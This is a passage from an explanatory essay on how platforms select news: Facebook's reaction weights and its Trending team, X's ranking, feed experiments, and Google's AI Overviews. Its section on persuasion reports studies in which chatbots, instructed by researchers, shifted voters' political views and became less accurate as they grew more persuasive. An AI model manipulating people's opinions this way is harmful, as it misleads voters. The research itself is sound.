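The article ranks first, although the user is eight times as likely to like the photo. Facebook later cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points, and planned to cut it to zero around October 2020. If the other weights stay the same, the first cut lowers the article's total to 1.77, still just ahead of the photo, and the second lowers it to 1.50, which puts the photo first. The article would also have ranked below the photo if it had come from someone the user knew only through a shared group, because the closeness multiplier would have reduced its original score to 1.20.

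### Where the weights came from

Facebook devised the metric in a hurry. Late in 2017 its users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and someone asked in an internal note how "rigorous research and science" could settle the value of a like or a comment in little over a month. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful. People cared more about who responded than about the type of response, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. Staff also used experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write, so the points partly measured how well a reaction kept people posting.

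Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, presented the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* as giving people more opportunities to interact with those they care about. By most of Facebook's own measures, it succeeded. Metz cites a 2019 research note that attributes increases in interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent on the feed to the metric. The metric did less well in some countries. In April 2018, staff found that it was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September they were combining the metric with more video in 11 countries.

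Other documents describe what the metric encouraged. A November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts drew more negative comments, and that the same was true of other popular publishers. In April 2019 staff recorded complaints from several European political parties that positive posts and posts about policy no longer reached people. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

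This evidence is suggestive at best. Upsetting stories may attract both clicks and angry comments however Facebook ranks them, and parties that had turned to negative campaigning had a reason to blame Facebook. But their account is consistent with Facebook's scoring, which gave a hostile five-word comment as many points as a friendly one.

In July 2020, Facebook staff reconsidered how many points an "angry" reaction should count for. They asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", and chose 0. The department thus helped set a number that affected the feeds of more than a third of the world's population.

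### The rule that the Trending editors followed

Facebook brought editors into Trending because people were unhappy with the software's choices. OODA Loop's *Facebook news selection is in hands of editors not algorithms* quotes a *Guardian* report that the company gave up a purely algorithmic list in 2014, after critics complained that users were seeing too little about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri. The editorial team at one point had as few as 12 people.

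*Information About Trending Topics*, an account by the Facebook executive Osofsky from the time of the dispute, explains how the Trending editors worked. An algorithm looked for topics that many users were suddenly mentioning, and a crawler checked news sites for breaking stories. The editors confirmed that each topic concerned a current event, which ruled out "#lunch", a topic people mention every day. They then assigned the topic a category and wrote a short description, using facts reported by at least three outlets from a list of more than a thousand. They rejected about 40% of the proposed topics, mostly as noise. A second algorithm personalised the list for each user.

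The editors also rated each topic's importance by checking the home pages of ten news organisations. According to Motherboard, which summarised a leaked 21-page version of the guidelines, a topic that led at least five of the ten was a "National Story" and one that led at least seven was a "Major Story". A "Nuclear" story had to lead all ten and needed an editor's approval, and was expected one to three times a year. The ten organisations included Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal* along with the BBC, CNN and the *New York Times*.

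The Trending editors were in much the same position as the wire editors Gieber visited in the 1950s. Facebook's users supplied the topics, and ten large newsrooms mostly determined which ones counted as important.

### The accusation of bias

In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published accusations by former members of Facebook's Trending team. Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news* summarises their claims that the team routinely left out stories on conservative topics that were popular with Facebook's users, and was instructed to add some other stories by hand. Facebook denied that its guidelines allowed political selection. It also renamed two of the editors' tools, from "blacklist" to "revisit" and from "injection" to "topic correction".

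Senator John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Facebook to explain. The committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About "Trending Topics" Bias Allegations* says he was particularly concerned that the company might mislead users by describing the list as the work of an objective algorithm.

Facebook's lawyers interviewed current and former editors and examined their decisions. *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics* (Stretch, 2016) reported that the editors had approved conservative and liberal topics "at virtually identical rates". Stretch found no systematic bias, though he could not rule out isolated cases. However, Facebook was investigating itself, and equal approval rates do not fully refute the accusation, because the topics proposed from each side may not have been equally newsworthy.

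Facebook's guidelines may explain the omission of right-wing stories better than the editors' politics do. Facebook told Thune that before July 2015 its guidance had "prevented or delayed" some popular topics because the major outlets had not covered them, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About "Trending Topics"*. Jay Rosen, a journalism professor quoted by The Baron, thought that editors without authority in the company had played safe by relying on established news organisations. A story that circulated only on right-wing sites could then drop out "for reasons of bureaucracy more than bias". If so, conservative readers had a real grievance, but editors with different politics would have done little to fix it.

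Facebook responded by giving the editors refresher training and no longer using the list of ten outlets to judge importance or the list of a thousand to confirm stories. Dropping the lists removed a likely source of the slant, but it also removed the requirement that three established outlets support what appeared in Trending.

### The dismissal and the false story

On Friday 26 August 2016, Facebook announced in *Search FYI* that people would no longer write the descriptions of Trending topics. Users would see a word or phrase and the number of people discussing it, with an excerpt from an automatically chosen article. Facebook said it wanted to offer Trending in more countries, which would be hard with summaries written by hand. Yahoo had faced the same problem with its directory. Facebook's other reason was unrelated to cost or to how well the software performed: after the accusations,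 it wanted its staff "to make fewer individual decisions about topics".

Quartz reported that the editors, 15 to 18 contract workers, learned of their dismissal at 4pm and had to leave the building by 5pm. A Facebook spokesperson told reporters that the company was moving to a team with "operations and technical skill sets", according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Eliminates Human Trending Topic Editors And Replaces Them With An Algorithm*. The new team would still check that topics were real news.

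Over that weekend Trending promoted an article that falsely claimed Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Gadgets 360's *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News*, a reprint from the *Washington Post*, traces the article through three partisan websites. Ending the Fed quoted National Insider Politics, which had taken the story from Conservative 101, whose only source was a *Vanity Fair* article about rivalries at Fox. The false headline seems to have stayed up for several hours before Kelly's name disappeared from the list on Monday morning.

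A person had approved the topic, although people often describe this as the failure of an unsupervised algorithm. A Facebook spokesperson said that the Trending team accepted it because enough articles and posts mentioned it, according to Engadget's *Facebook highlights false news story in its trending topics* (2016). The company also said that its editors had believed the report at first, according to Associated Press' *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* (2016). The old rule, which required three established outlets to report a claim, would probably have stopped this one. Facebook had dropped that rule in May, three months before it dismissed the editors trained to check stories. The failure therefore shows the harm of losing a checking procedure along with the people who knew how to use it, but it provides little evidence about whether people or software choose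 better.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that ranking systems in general do the most harm when they displace established processes that gave people good reason to trust what they read, and that removing bad posts one at a time does not fix the underlying problem.

The Kelly story was one of several mistakes. Ingram (2016) reports in *Facebook Still Has a Fake News Problem* that the *Washington Post* recorded the trending topics every hour from 31 August to 22 September and found five stories that were "indisputably fake" and three that were "profoundly inaccurate". A former member of the team called this "beyond predictable". Nobody had kept a similar count while the editors were there, so it is impossible to say how much worse the list became.

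Taking a story off the Trending list did not remove it from Facebook either. On 10 September Conservative 101 posted the Kelly story on its page under almost the same headline, and Poynter (2016) counted 13,000 reactions to that post by late October. The post spread through the main feed, over which the Trending editors had never had any influence.

Facebook closed Trending in June 2018. In *Removing Trending From Facebook*, Hardiman (2018) explained that people found it less and less useful, that it was available in only five countries, and that it produced under 1.5% of Facebook's clicks to news publishers.

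### Managers and owners kept control

After the editors were gone, Facebook's managers continued to make editorial decisions, but about whole categories of content. When they introduced the "meaningful social interactions" metric in January 2018, they also decided that people should see less from publishers and brands. Mosseri warned that pages might lose reach, viewing time and referrals (visits to other sites through links on Facebook). The magazine *Slate* received 28 million clicks from Facebook in January 2017, almost a third of its visits from outside sources. *The Great Facebook Crash* (Oremus, 2018), which *Slate* published in June 2018, describes how much publishers had lost.

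Journalists had to guess what Facebook wanted, whereas Mr. Gates had been able to ask his publisher what the policy was. For *Negotiated Autonomy*, Peterson-Salahuddin and Diakopoulos (2020) interviewed 18 people who worked for American news organisations, 15 of whom had thought about how the algorithms treated their stories. Most believed that engagement mattered most, but they disagreed about how platforms measured it, and some suspected that Facebook hid publishers' posts to make them pay for promotion. These theories influenced what the interviewees covered, but they weighed them against their own ideas of what was newsworthy.

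Meta began reducing political content in the Facebook feed in 2021, stopped recommending it on Instagram and Threads in 2024 unless users asked for it, and brought it back in January 2025. It has blocked news altogether in Canada since 2023.

Control over the feed is more personal at X. In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the ranking scores of posts by Elon Musk, the company's owner, by 1,000 after one of them received fewer views than a post by President Biden.

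X has since given more of the ranking to AI. In January 2026 it published code for a system that uses a model based on Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI, to predict each user's responses from their past activity. According to PPC Land, X's documentation says it removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". This refers mainly to how the system makes its predictions, and the company still has to decide how much weight to give each predicted reaction.

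X has kept adjusting the system since. In July it began to rank replies higher when they come from people the user already follows, according to *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026). In early December, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code with the help of Claude, listed the current weights. A like was worth 0.708 points, and a reply between people who follow each other was worth 20. A predicted "not interested" subtracted 55.72 points, up from 43.2 in August. Two of the increases in between were exactly 10%, which looks more like a manual change than something a model learned from data. X had also begun labelling posts that fish for replies, and its description of the label says that predicted replies to those posts do not count. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, because one switch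 is missing from the public code.

### Experiments with the feed

Researchers have compared ranked feeds with chronological ones to learn whether ranking changes what people think. In the largest such study, Guess and colleagues (2023), academics worked with Meta around the 2020 American election. For three months, they gave some of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users a chronological feed, while the others kept the usual ranking. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But their political attitudes, their knowledge and their feelings about the other party did not measurably change.

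Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected in a letter to *Science*, which had published the study, that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed during the experiment, so the ranked feed may have compared better with the chronological one than it would have at another time. The objection applies mainly to the findings about what people saw. The comparison of attitudes is still valid for those three months, although it cannot show what the normal ranking would have done, or how years of using it had already affected people before the study began.

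Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could study that last possibility in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because some X users had already chosen the chronological feed. They ran the study without X's help. In July 2023 they recruited active American users through the survey firm YouGov, 76% of whom were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 participants, about 85% of whom said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

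The table shows the change, in percentage points, compared with people who began on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on (1,206 people) | Ranking switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
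| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column, and none in the second, are statistically significant. A small sample does not explain the lack of an effect among people who switched the ranking off, because far more people switched it off than on. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

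Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. Using a browser extension that recorded some participants' feeds, they found that news organisations supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the ranked one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. People who switched the ranking on began to follow conservative activists. If they later switched back to the chronological feed, they would still see posts from those accounts, because that feed shows posts from everyone a user follows.

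The experiment gives only indirect evidence that switching the ranking off fails to undo the effect of switching it on, because no participant did both. The two columns describe different people, and those who had chosen a chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got the same result, but they accept that a trait they did not measure, such as a desire for control, could account for part of it. The direction of the effect may also be specific to X in 2023, though Musk was not necessarily the cause, since an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company.

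More targeted changes to the ranking can affect how people feel about their political opponents. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), also in *Science*, wrote a browser extension that used a language model to find posts on X expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and moved them up or down the feed. They tested it on 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Seeing fewer such posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The effect was small, but the test was short, and the researchers didn't need X's permission to run it.

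### What users say they want

Platforms often defend engagement ranking by arguing that it gives people what they want, as shown by what they do. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead asked 806 Twitter users to rate posts from their own ranked and chronological feeds. Among the political posts, 62% of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% attacked the other side, compared with 38%. Participants slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but not the ranked political posts, which made them feel worse about their political opponents.

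Milli and colleagues then reordered the posts by the participants' own ratings of what they wanted to see, rather than by their clicks. This reduced the anger and hostility but risked showing people more of what they already agreed with.

Only a minority of people favour having either algorithms or editors select their news. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2023, an international survey, 30% of respondents thought that automatic selection based on what they had read before was a good way to get news, down from 36% in 2016. Slightly fewer, 27%, thought the same of selection by editors and journalists. The answers about automatic selection concern the general idea, and someone who approves of it may not approve of a formula that gives an angry comment 30 points.

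### Control over the feed

The *rule* for Trending was a document in plain English. Anyone who read the leaked copy could see which ten outlets counted and argue about whether they were the right ones. The rule for the feed is a set of weights that managers can change in an afternoon, and outsiders usually learn of them from a leak or, at X, by reading code. Ordinarily, the feed's rule is *applied* without any human involvement. A dozen or so editors could look at each trending topic, but no staff could look at every post in every user's feed.

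Trending was easier to contest because people made the decisions. Former editors could describe what they had done, a senator could demand an explanation, and lawyers could question the staff. Facebook then replaced the people whose judgement was in dispute, which left fewer individual decisions to question. Roth (2021) argues in *The New Gatekeepers* that nobody could now study Google or Facebook as White studied Mr. Gates, because the companies keep their algorithms secret. This is too pessimistic about research, because academics have used browser extensions to examine and even alter feeds without the companies' consent. The argument fits a publisher or political party better when its audience suddenly shrinks. Facebook's staff wrote down the European parties' complaints, but nobody was obliged to answer them.

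How easy *exit* is depends on who is leaving. Publishers could stop posting on Facebook, but they would lose readers they had no other way of reaching. X users can leave the ranked feed by choosing another tab, and EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Three-quarters of the participants in the X experiment had been using the ranked feed, which was the default. Users who switch to the chronological feed still follow the same accounts, including any that the ranking led them to.

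## AI answers that replace lists of links

Search rankings and social media feeds arrange material that other people have written, whereas an AI answer is new text that a language model writes in reply to a question, usually with links to some of its sources. Google began placing these answers, called AI Overviews, above its search results for all American users in May 2024. In 2025 it added AI Mode, where people converse with a model instead of reading a list of results. ChatGPT, Perplexity and other chatbots also search the web and write answers from what they find.

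Earlier gatekeepers also wrote about other people's work. Yahoo's surfers added comments to listings, and Facebook's Trending editors described each topic in a line or two. But these texts were the same for every reader and were meant mainly to lead people to something else, whereas people often read an AI answer without going on to another source.

### One question, step by step

*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) reproduces Google's results for "who is hosting 2026 olympics" with and without an AI Overview. Google publishes only an outline of how it produces AI Overviews, but the general method, retrieval-augmented generation, is well known. Software finds relevant passages, and a model writes from them instead of relying only on what it learned in training. For the Olympics question, the process runs roughly as follows.

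1. Google's software decides whether to write an Overview at all. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Of those phrased as questions, 64.7% produced an Overview, compared with 9.5% of the others. Only 7.5% of queries about politics did.
2. The software rewrites the question as one or more searches, which Google calls "query fan-out". The Olympics question doesn't mention winter, so the system might search for the host cities of the 2026 Winter Olympics, and perhaps for the dates and venues as well. (These searches are a guess, because Google doesn't show them.)
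3. It retrieves pages and chooses passages from them, and everything else on the web drops out. This choice does not simply follow the ranking. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same query.
4. A version of Google's Gemini model writes the text. The Overview in Zhang and colleagues' example names Milan and Cortina d'Ampezzo, gives the dates, and adds that two cities had never before co-hosted the Winter Olympics. Wikipedia's article, which Google also displayed, has a more careful version: these were the first Games to be "officially co-hosted by two cities". The missing word matters, because earlier Winter Games had also spread events over several towns while naming only one as host.
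5. The system attaches links, typically about eight. A desktop screen highlights no more than three of them, and a phone may show none until the user asks for more.
6. Google places the Overview on the page, usually above everything else, and hides part of a longer text behind a "Show more" button.

Little is at stake in this example, and Wikipedia's excerpt would have answered the question without a click. The third and fourth steps matter more when sources disagree. In a ranked list, an account that Google ranks lower, perhaps sixth, still appears under its own headline and its publisher's name. With an Overview, it appears further down the page, below a text that may already have settled the question for the reader. In AI Mode or a chatbot, there is no list. In this respect AI answers are closer to Mr. Gates's newspaper than to a search engine, since his readers never saw the nine-tenths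 he rejected.

### How many people read AI answers

Google's AI Overviews have over 2.5 billion monthly users, according to company figures in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode had passed one billion and that the company had combined the two into "one seamless Search experience". The separate Gemini app reached a billion users by October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

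Google's AI Overviews spread across countries just as fast. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, so that any change would come from Google and not from what people were asking. Overviews appeared in seven countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. In the United States, the share of queries that produced one rose from 42% to 67%.

The share is much lower in other samples, because short queries and searches for a particular site seldom produce an Overview. About 18% of the searches that a panel of Americans made in March 2025 produced one, compared with about 42% in another American sample from early 2026.

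Far fewer people deliberately turn to AI for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on an international survey, puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% of respondents called AI their main source. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Press Gazette notes that use did not rise in Britain or the United States. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of everyone else.

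These survey figures exclude AI Overviews, which appear to people who only meant to search. For breaking news, Google shows a row of articles instead of an Overview, although a question about the background to the same event may still bring up an Overview.

### Experiments on clicks

Publishers fear that people who have read an AI answer will not visit the pages it came from. The best evidence comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a randomised experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a Chrome extension and used Google as usual for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's normal page, and the remaining 295 had all their searches sent to AI Mode.

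| Searches for which Google produced an Overview | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |

Overviews therefore cut clicks to outside sites by 38% on the searches where they appeared. Agarwal and Sen reported a 39.8% loss in a later version of the paper. On searches where Google had no Overview to show, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference. The whole effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page. Clicks on ads did not measurably change, but few people in either group clicked on them.

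Across all searches, including those that don't trigger Overviews, people made 0.52 clicks to outside sites per search on the normal page and 0.64 when the extension removed Overviews. This loss of about 19% is the better figure for judging how Overviews affect web traffic as a whole.

In AI Mode, the number fell to 0.36, even though Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search. This result is less reliable because many participants dropped out or found a way around the extension, and those who stayed probably minded AI Mode least.

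Two comparisons without random assignment give mixed results. Zhang and colleagues mention an estimate that Overviews reduced visits to English Wikipedia by about 15%. Their own study compares discussion groups on Reddit. Google's ordinary results include Reddit's sexually explicit groups, but its rules bar Overviews from citing them. After Overviews spread to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other groups rose by 12% relative to the explicit ones.

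Zhang and colleagues think Overviews replace visits when people want a fact, but lead them to a discussion when they want other people's experiences. The increase in Reddit comments was 2.3 times as large in groups devoted to opinion and advice as in factual ones, and this difference largely disappeared once AI Mode let people ask follow-up questions on Google. However, the study measured comments rather than visits, and any other change that favoured Reddit's ordinary groups at the time would produce the same pattern.

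People's browsing records fit the experiment. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for the Pew Research Center in March 2025. Participants clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of visits to pages with one. The gap in clicks on results remained after adjusting for the wording of the query and each person's habits, but the two kinds of page may still come from different kinds of questions. The researchers also collected the results pages in April, weeks after the searches, so they may have misjudged which searches originally had an Overview.

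### Publishers' losses and Google's reply

Publishers' traffic has fallen by more than the experiment would predict. Google referrals to hundreds of publishers dropped 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). Chartbeat's figures for all search referrals show that, over two years, small publishers lost 60%, medium-sized ones 47% and large ones 22% (VandeHei, 2026, *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*). Ziff Davis, which owns many technology and games sites, reported that its unpaid Google referrals fell about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

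Such before-and-after counts reflect everything that changed in between. Americans already had Overviews in July 2025, so Chartbeat's 40% fall cannot measure the effect of introducing them in the United States. Even removing Overviews altogether changed total clicks by only about a fifth in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The rest of the fall could come from the growth of AI Mode, people asking chatbots instead of Google, changes to Google's ranking, or less interest in the news. Publishers may also depend more than other sites on the kinds of search that produce an Overview.

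The timing suggests that Google contributed to publishers' loss of traffic. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) separates visits through search from direct visits to a publisher's site. Before Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, direct visits were already falling while search referrals held roughly steady. Afterwards both fell. But Google also made a major change to its ranking in August 2024, and AI Overviews can hardly explain a decline in direct visits that began before they existed.

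Google introduced AI Overviews in France only in the summer of 2026. About seven weeks later, Louis Dreyfus, the head of Le Monde's publishing group, said its audience had not suddenly dropped. Search Engine Journal's *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven’t Hurt Its Audience So Far* suggests the paper may be less exposed than others because its apps supplied 36% of its traffic in August and it earns money from subscribers as well as from advertising. Dreyfus didn't release figures for Google referrals, which could have fallen without much effect on the total. He also said publishers elsewhere had told him of losses of up to 50% on health, food and motoring pages. The French press alliance that had complained to the competition authority also reported no massive effect so far, but seven weeks that include August are a poor test of how Overviews affect traffic.

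Google disputes that AI answers have greatly reduced traffic to websites. In August 2025 it said that total unpaid clicks from its search engine were roughly stable from year to year, and that more of them were "quality clicks", after which people did not immediately return. *Google Defends AI Search Features as Publishers Report Traffic Losses* (2025) points out that the company published no data to support this. In July 2026 Pichai said that Google's AI features sent websites billions of clicks every week, but that figure doesn't show how many clicks the same searches would have produced without AI.

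Agarwal and Sen tested parts of Google's defence. People who clicked on a result after seeing an Overview were no less likely to return straight to the search page, and they didn't stay longer on the site. People with Overviews also didn't search more, although two weeks may be too short for habits to change. Google says that its AI features increase searching over time, and Xinhua reports that the number of queries grew in the third quarter of 2026 at its fastest rate in five years. Searches would have to rise by about 23% to make up for the clicks lost in the experiment, but Google doesn't publish the growth rate. Google's claim about total clicks and the publishers' complaints could both be true, because clicks may have moved to sites such as Reddit and YouTube.

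### Accuracy and sources

When people seldom open the sources, the AI answer has to represent them accurately. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the pages the Overview cited.

| How the claim compared with the cited pages | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
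| Supported in less specific terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30pm |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024 (one source had 2023) |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) |
| Not found | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival |

The last three rows add up to 11%, after rounding. An unsupported claim can still be true; AXS, for example, may well sell the tickets. Some claims in the "not found" row may have had a source that the researchers could not read, because they had no access to cited pages on Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, which Overviews cite often. Errors in the model's verdicts are a smaller concern, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled.

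Choosing better sources would not solve the problem. The domains cited in Overviews had higher credibility scores on average than the other first-page results, 0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Xu and colleagues found little connection between the quality of an Overview's sources and how faithfully it represented them. (Aral and colleagues had found AI answers citing less credible sources than ordinary search did. They used earlier data and a cruder rating, so Google may have improved, or the two measures may simply disagree.)

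*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest study of AI answers about news, found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of the answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

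The gap between the 45% and Xu and colleagues' 11% is misleadingly large because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of claims. An Overview contains about 13 claims. If each had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, 78% of Overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. Unsupported claims probably cluster in some Overviews, which would lower that figure. The journalists, for their part, counted only problems they considered significant. They also had an interest in the result, since they were judging how competitors for their audience used their own reporting. Companies have since replaced all the models the journalists tested.

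Voting rules make a clearer test, because an answer about a deadline is either right or wrong, and a wrong one can stop somebody from voting. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 14% of their answers about how to vote in October were wrong or out of date. The error rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of the testing had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said the ordinary website gave similar results.

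Links do not necessarily make readers more careful. Aral and colleagues cite a large experiment in which people trusted AI answers more when the answers included references, even if the references were wrong or invented. The effect was strongest among people with less education.

### Chatbots that try to persuade

An accurate AI answer can still favour one side, and unlike a ranked list of links, it can include arguments that the model wrote. Two large sets of experiments published in December 2025 measured how much chatbots can change people's political opinions when instructed to do so.

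In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. A conversation was about 40% to 50% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%, mainly by getting the model to offer more facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate.

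*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested whether conversations with a chatbot changed voters' support for candidates in real elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. These effects are larger than those usually found for political video advertisements.

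In the experiments, the researchers recruited people, chose the subject and told the model to persuade them, and most participants stayed for several exchanges. In ordinary use, someone who looks up a candidate may read two sentences and leave, and a campaign that built such a chatbot would first have to get undecided voters to talk to it. The results are therefore best read as showing what a company or government could achieve if it gave a widely used chatbot the same instructions, rather than how chatbots now affect their users.

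Xu and colleagues cite an experiment that came closer to everyday searching by using imitation search pages. Participants only read AI summaries, but the summaries still changed their attitudes and support for policies.

### What readers gain

Many people who use chatbots for news want something a list of links does not offer. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of these users said they wanted more depth or explanation, 39% found chatbots faster than other ways of getting news, and 33% used them to translate news into their own language. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that questions in Google's AI Mode are about three times as long as ordinary searches. Keyword search handled long questions with several conditions badly, because the searcher had to split them up and assemble the answer from different pages.

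Aral and colleagues cite two randomised experiments in which people using search tools based on language models finished a task in half the time. When the model was right, they were about as accurate as people using ordinary search, but when it was wrong, they tended to follow it.

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI answers can broaden what people read. The experiment covered 37,561 readers who searched the *Washington Post*'s website in October and November 2024. The newspaper randomly chose some of them to see an AI answer, with links to up to five articles, above the usual results. These readers searched 29% more often than the others. They opened fewer articles per search but 6% more overall, and the topics they encountered were more varied. They also had more topics in common with one another, which is relevant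 to the worry that personalised news leaves people with nothing to discuss.

Most of that gain depends on counting displayed answers as read. When only opened articles count, the most widely read topics reached 35.1% of readers with AI answers and 36.9% of those without. Lee and colleagues also inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited, so they did not measure what the answer's text left out. The *Post* also had an advantage over the sites that usually supply Google, because every link led to another of its own pages, while Google users who search again stay with Google.

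Aral and colleagues found less variety in AI answers than in ordinary search results, which seems to contradict this. The two findings could both be true if readers come across more subjects but get only one account of each.

Agarwal and Sen found that Overviews did not make people measurably happier with search. Participants rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5, with or without Overviews. A survey at the end of two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on some searches. Participants who had to use AI Mode for every search gave it about 3, but people who choose to ask it a long question may rate it differently.

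### Control over the answer

The companies set the *rule*, much of which determines when to answer at all. In Aral and colleagues' sample, 1% of Covid queries produced an Overview in 2024 and 66% did a year later, though Google had announced no change. Aral and colleagues connect the increase with President Trump's January 2025 order against government pressure on platforms to remove misinformation, but two rounds of queries a year apart cannot show when or why Google changed its policy. The rest of the rule is spread over the model's training, its instructions and the software that finds its sources. Even the company's engineers could not write it out as Facebook once wrote out the points it gave for a like or an angry comment.

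Software applies the rule to every question and writes an answer that nobody at the company reads beforehand. Mr. Gates rejected stories but left the writing to reporters and agencies. With AI answers, software now does both the selecting and the writing, although people still write nearly everything it draws on.

People can't *contest* an answer unless they know what it said. The same question can produce different text and sources at different times, so a publisher who hears that an Overview has misrepresented an article may be unable to find that Overview again. Readers can check the links, but in Chapekis and colleagues' study they did so on about one visit in a hundred. Researchers can test thousands of queries from outside, as Xu and colleagues did, and such tests found most of the errors described here.

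*Exit* is hard for publishers. In spring 2026 the controls that kept a page out of Overviews also affected how it appeared in ordinary search, a problem that has since led to lawsuits, licensing deals and new rules. *Exit* is easier for readers. A free browser extension hides Overviews, and adding "udm=14" to the address of a Google search brings back a plain list of links. Some of the people Agarwal and Sen assigned to AI Mode installed other extensions that restored the list of links. Among participants whose Overviews the researchers had quietly removed, over 95% noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

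## Two older bottlenecks opened by law: the Associated Press and airline booking screens

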